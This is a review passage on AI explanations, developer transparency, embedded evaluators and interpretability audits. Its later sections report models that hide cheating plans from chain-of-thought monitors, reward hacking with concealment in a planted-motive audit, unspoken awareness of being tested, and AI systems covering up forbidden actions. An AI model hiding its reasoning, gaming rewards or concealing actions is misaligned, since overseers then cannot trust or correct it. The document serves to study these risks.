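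Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried similar prompts with 108 people who answered questions about meals for diabetes patients. Asking participants to enter their own confidence increased their engagement, but neither this nor AI-generated questions significantly improved accuracy. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

People can put more effort into a decision and still be worse at judging when to rely on AI advice. In Johnson (2026), *Raising the Stakes*, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, using AI advice without explanations. Johnson told some of them that the disease was life-threatening and offered them a larger bonus for accuracy. This group took longer over each case than the others but accepted more wrong advice, possibly because pressure made them doubt their own judgement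 on a difficult task. However, they rated the diagnoses as no more important than the others did, so it is unclear how strongly they felt the higher stakes.

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that people made better decisions when they were shown fewer, selected explanations. GPT-4 argued how each fact about a person might support another model's prediction of that person's income or risk of reoffending. These arguments were guesses, so they could be plausible without reflecting the model's actual reasons. Showing people all the arguments, or one at a time in random order, did not significantly improve their accuracy. Accuracy rose and over-reliance fell when a program showed fewer arguments, chosen using what it had learned from people's past reactions.

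This is good news for decision quality, but it does little for explainability. The program selects arguments for their effect on the reader, so a user who decides better because of them may still misunderstand how the model works. A bank that must explain to an applicant the procedure it actually applied could not use these arguments to do so.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Researchers disagree on what counts as over-reliance. The officers with explanations accepted 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so their over-reliance is 80% by the traditional measure, which counts every wrong answer they accepted. A newer measure counts only the cases where they had the right answer before seeing the AI's advice. If they had already made the same mistake as the AI in 10 of the 20 cases, and had started with the right answer in the other 10 but abandoned it in 6, their over-reliance would be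 60% by this measure.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional approach, ten took the newer approach, and two took a third, which measures whether the AI's influence improved or worsened each decision. The newer approach separates mistakes caused by the advice from those people would have made anyway, but it works only if people answer before they see the advice. Answering first may change how they use the advice. Many studies also report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but neither figure shows whether they were right to do so.

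### Doctors, loan officers and rejected applicants

In 20 of those 22 studies, most or all of the evidence came from lay people, often crowd workers. Such experiments can show cause and effect, because researchers assign explanations at random and know the correct answers. They give good reason to expect that a fluent explanation will make some people accept bad advice. They cannot show how often this would happen to a doctor who has examined the patient, or to a loan officer who has handled thousands of files and must answer for the losses. Professional experience may not prevent this, though, since the type of participant made no significant difference in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

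Short experiments also give people little chance to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, and participants never learned whether they had been right. In experiments that gave explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no gain. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

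If explanations are useful because people get feedback on their decisions, they should help radiologists who later see biopsy results more than they help loan officers. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a customer repaid, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A bank could partly compensate by training officers on old loans with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong.

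The experiments are least informative about people who have been refused a loan. A refused applicant needs to notice that the bank mistyped her income, or to work out what change would get her the loan. The experiments instead measure how accurately people decide when given advice. A relevant test would give people an explanation and ask them to find a planted error or predict the model's decision on a changed application. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output, to keep the results comparable. The small average effect on decision quality is therefore a poor reason to refuse applicants an explanation.

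## What can auditors learn from company records and from inside the model?

Auditors can spend weeks on one system, and a developer may show them material that it keeps from everyone else. They need this time and access most with foundation models, large models that a few companies train on huge amounts of data and many others build into their products. A bank that buys a chatbot built on such a model usually cannot tell an auditor what data the model was trained on, so the auditor has to examine the developer's records, the model's written reasoning or the numbers inside the model.

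### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each recording whether a company adequately discloses a particular piece of information. The average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Developers disclose least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. They publish many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with those tests. Without that information, an auditor cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

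Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the index changed. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, adding some on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so the scores also reflect how much effort companies put into the index. Still, some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

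A company can also let anyone download its model and still disclose little about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer their main models for download, and their scores averaged 30. An auditor can run such a model on any input and inspect every step of its calculation without learning what data it was trained on.

### Letting assessors inside

Some developers now show outsiders material that they will not publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In October 2026, it began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic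 can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger because they use an employee's access as the starting point. Under both arrangements, the company has a say in what gets published.

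Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, may have trouble staying independent in this sense. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and an evaluator that hopes to be bought has a reason to assess the buyer leniently.

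Redactions can also leave the public with an assessor's conclusion but not the evidence needed to check it. In CK's case, a court or authority could decide whether to release the secret material. METR cannot make that decision about material that Anthropic requires it to redact.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

Auditors can also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer. Models sometimes openly describe a shortcut they are about to take. Reading these steps takes little effort, but training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

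In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. The researchers therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure directly on models' written reasoning.

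Even without that mistake, the record may still be incomplete, because newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

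*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment showing that a reason can affect a model's answer without appearing in the text. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but placed a formula in its background instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the formula was removed. This behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

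### Turning activations into text

Auditors who cannot rely on the written reasoning can look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations is known as mechanistic interpretability. The raw numbers mean nothing to a reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders to describe them in words. The method has four steps:

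1. The researchers run a text through the model they want to study and copy an activation, h, from one of its middle or later layers.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖<sup>2</sup>, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.

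To score the result, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of the average)

If the reconstruction had an error of 3 and the average had an error of 10, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses before the main training began.

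Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue, appeared in the message. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the examples can be checked without trusting the descriptions.

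In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model gave 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this.

The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, since it might then behave better than in normal use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% for real conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs tended to appear less often, as expected.

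Nobody can check these percentages directly, and they can be too low. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each long response and often missed the relevant passage.

### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also tested the method on a model whose hidden motive researchers already knew. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of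 the time with other tools.

This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. When the auditor could instead search the model's early training data, which included invented documents about the flaws, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Real training data may not contain documents like these. Even so, the result suggests that auditors should ask for the training data, which companies rarely disclose, as well as access to the model.

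### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can decode, whether or not they are true. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "pirates" whenever an activation was about loans, the reconstructor could learn that "pirates" meant loans and accurately rebuild the activation from a false description.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that came close to this. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, the researchers replaced the initial guesses with entirely implausible statements. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that started from plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Much of the plausibility of these descriptions may therefore come from the initial guesses.

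Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the verbalizer is unlikely to hide much information in its exact wording. But this test would not detect the pirate code, because a French translation would still mention pirates.

Their own autoencoders also produced descriptions with invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, while the reconstructions improved. Claims were true more often when they concerned broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

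Changing a description and watching the model's response gives better evidence. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet it would normally have ended with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited description and pushed the model's own activation in that direction. The change worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings, so the description had evidently captured something that influenced the next line.

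Such checks take time, and the method takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so auditors cannot practically apply it to all of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens and have to choose which parts to examine.

### Reading single neurons

Goodfire's researchers think auditors could read parts of the network directly. A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is one number. Researchers had largely stopped trying to explain networks neuron by neuron because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In an early image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate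 activations into simpler features.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. He thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. He also reported that newer network designs made 99–100% of the neurons in the image model's last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

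A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published measurements on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Parts of this model consist of "experts", groups of neurons that it uses only for some tokens. Each time the model ran, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these expert layers. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Someone explaining a particular output might therefore be able to ignore most of these neurons. The ignored neurons may still matter for other outputs, because a neuron that is weak on one text may be strong on another.

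The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, its description only has to separate passages about Colorado from passages about almost anything else. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

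The essay drew strong objections. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The November study partly answers Potts, since it reports measurements on a current language model. It does less to answer Hilton, because even a correct description of every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to refuse a loan. Tigges and colleagues also find that descriptions are most precise for strong activations, and that some neurons really have several unrelated roles. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour may care most about the cases that a short description leaves out.

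### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

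In a demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, so that it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found many apparently significant matches between its activations and whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. The classifier's success showed that this information was present in the activations, but not that the network had learned to use it.

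Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance matches. To deal with the rest, the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. Twenty copies can be enough, because if the real network gives a stronger result than all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Sparse autoencoders need this check too, since other researchers have found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

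Passing the test still does not show that an explanation is the right one. Suppose a lending model has two internal pathways, one that reacts to income and one to job title, and either is enough to refuse an applicant. One auditor switches off the first pathway, sees no change, and concludes that income did not matter. Another switches off the second and concludes the same about job title. Both are wrong, but only switching off both pathways together would reveal it. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit their evidence instead of picking one.

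The implausible autoencoder shows the same problem, because two very different sets of descriptions reconstructed the activations almost equally well. The evidence in the Russian case is stronger because the researchers found the faulty training examples. This criticism also applies fairly little to Goodfire's result on weak activations, which measures how well a trained model still works. It applies more to Goodfire's neuron descriptions, so an auditor should ask how well the same procedure does on an untrained copy of the model.

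### Why two laboratories changed course

Many researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, so that an auditor could read a model as a programmer reads code. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had dropped this aim as its main focus and would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposed measuring progress with tasks on today's models that have a testable result. The hunt for the planted motive is one such task, and it shows why these tests are useful, since sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor even when their features looked meaningful.

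Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, so the team wants to detect unspoken misbehaviour from activations. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

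Cammarata concludes nearly the opposite, that understanding whole networks may be much more feasible than researchers feared. The two laboratories' choice does not prove him wrong, because DeepMind's team made it before his essay appeared and Anthropic's team has urgent incidents to investigate. Someone investigating one incident can also use a partial and sometimes mistaken tool, as long as it leads to evidence such as a faulty training example.
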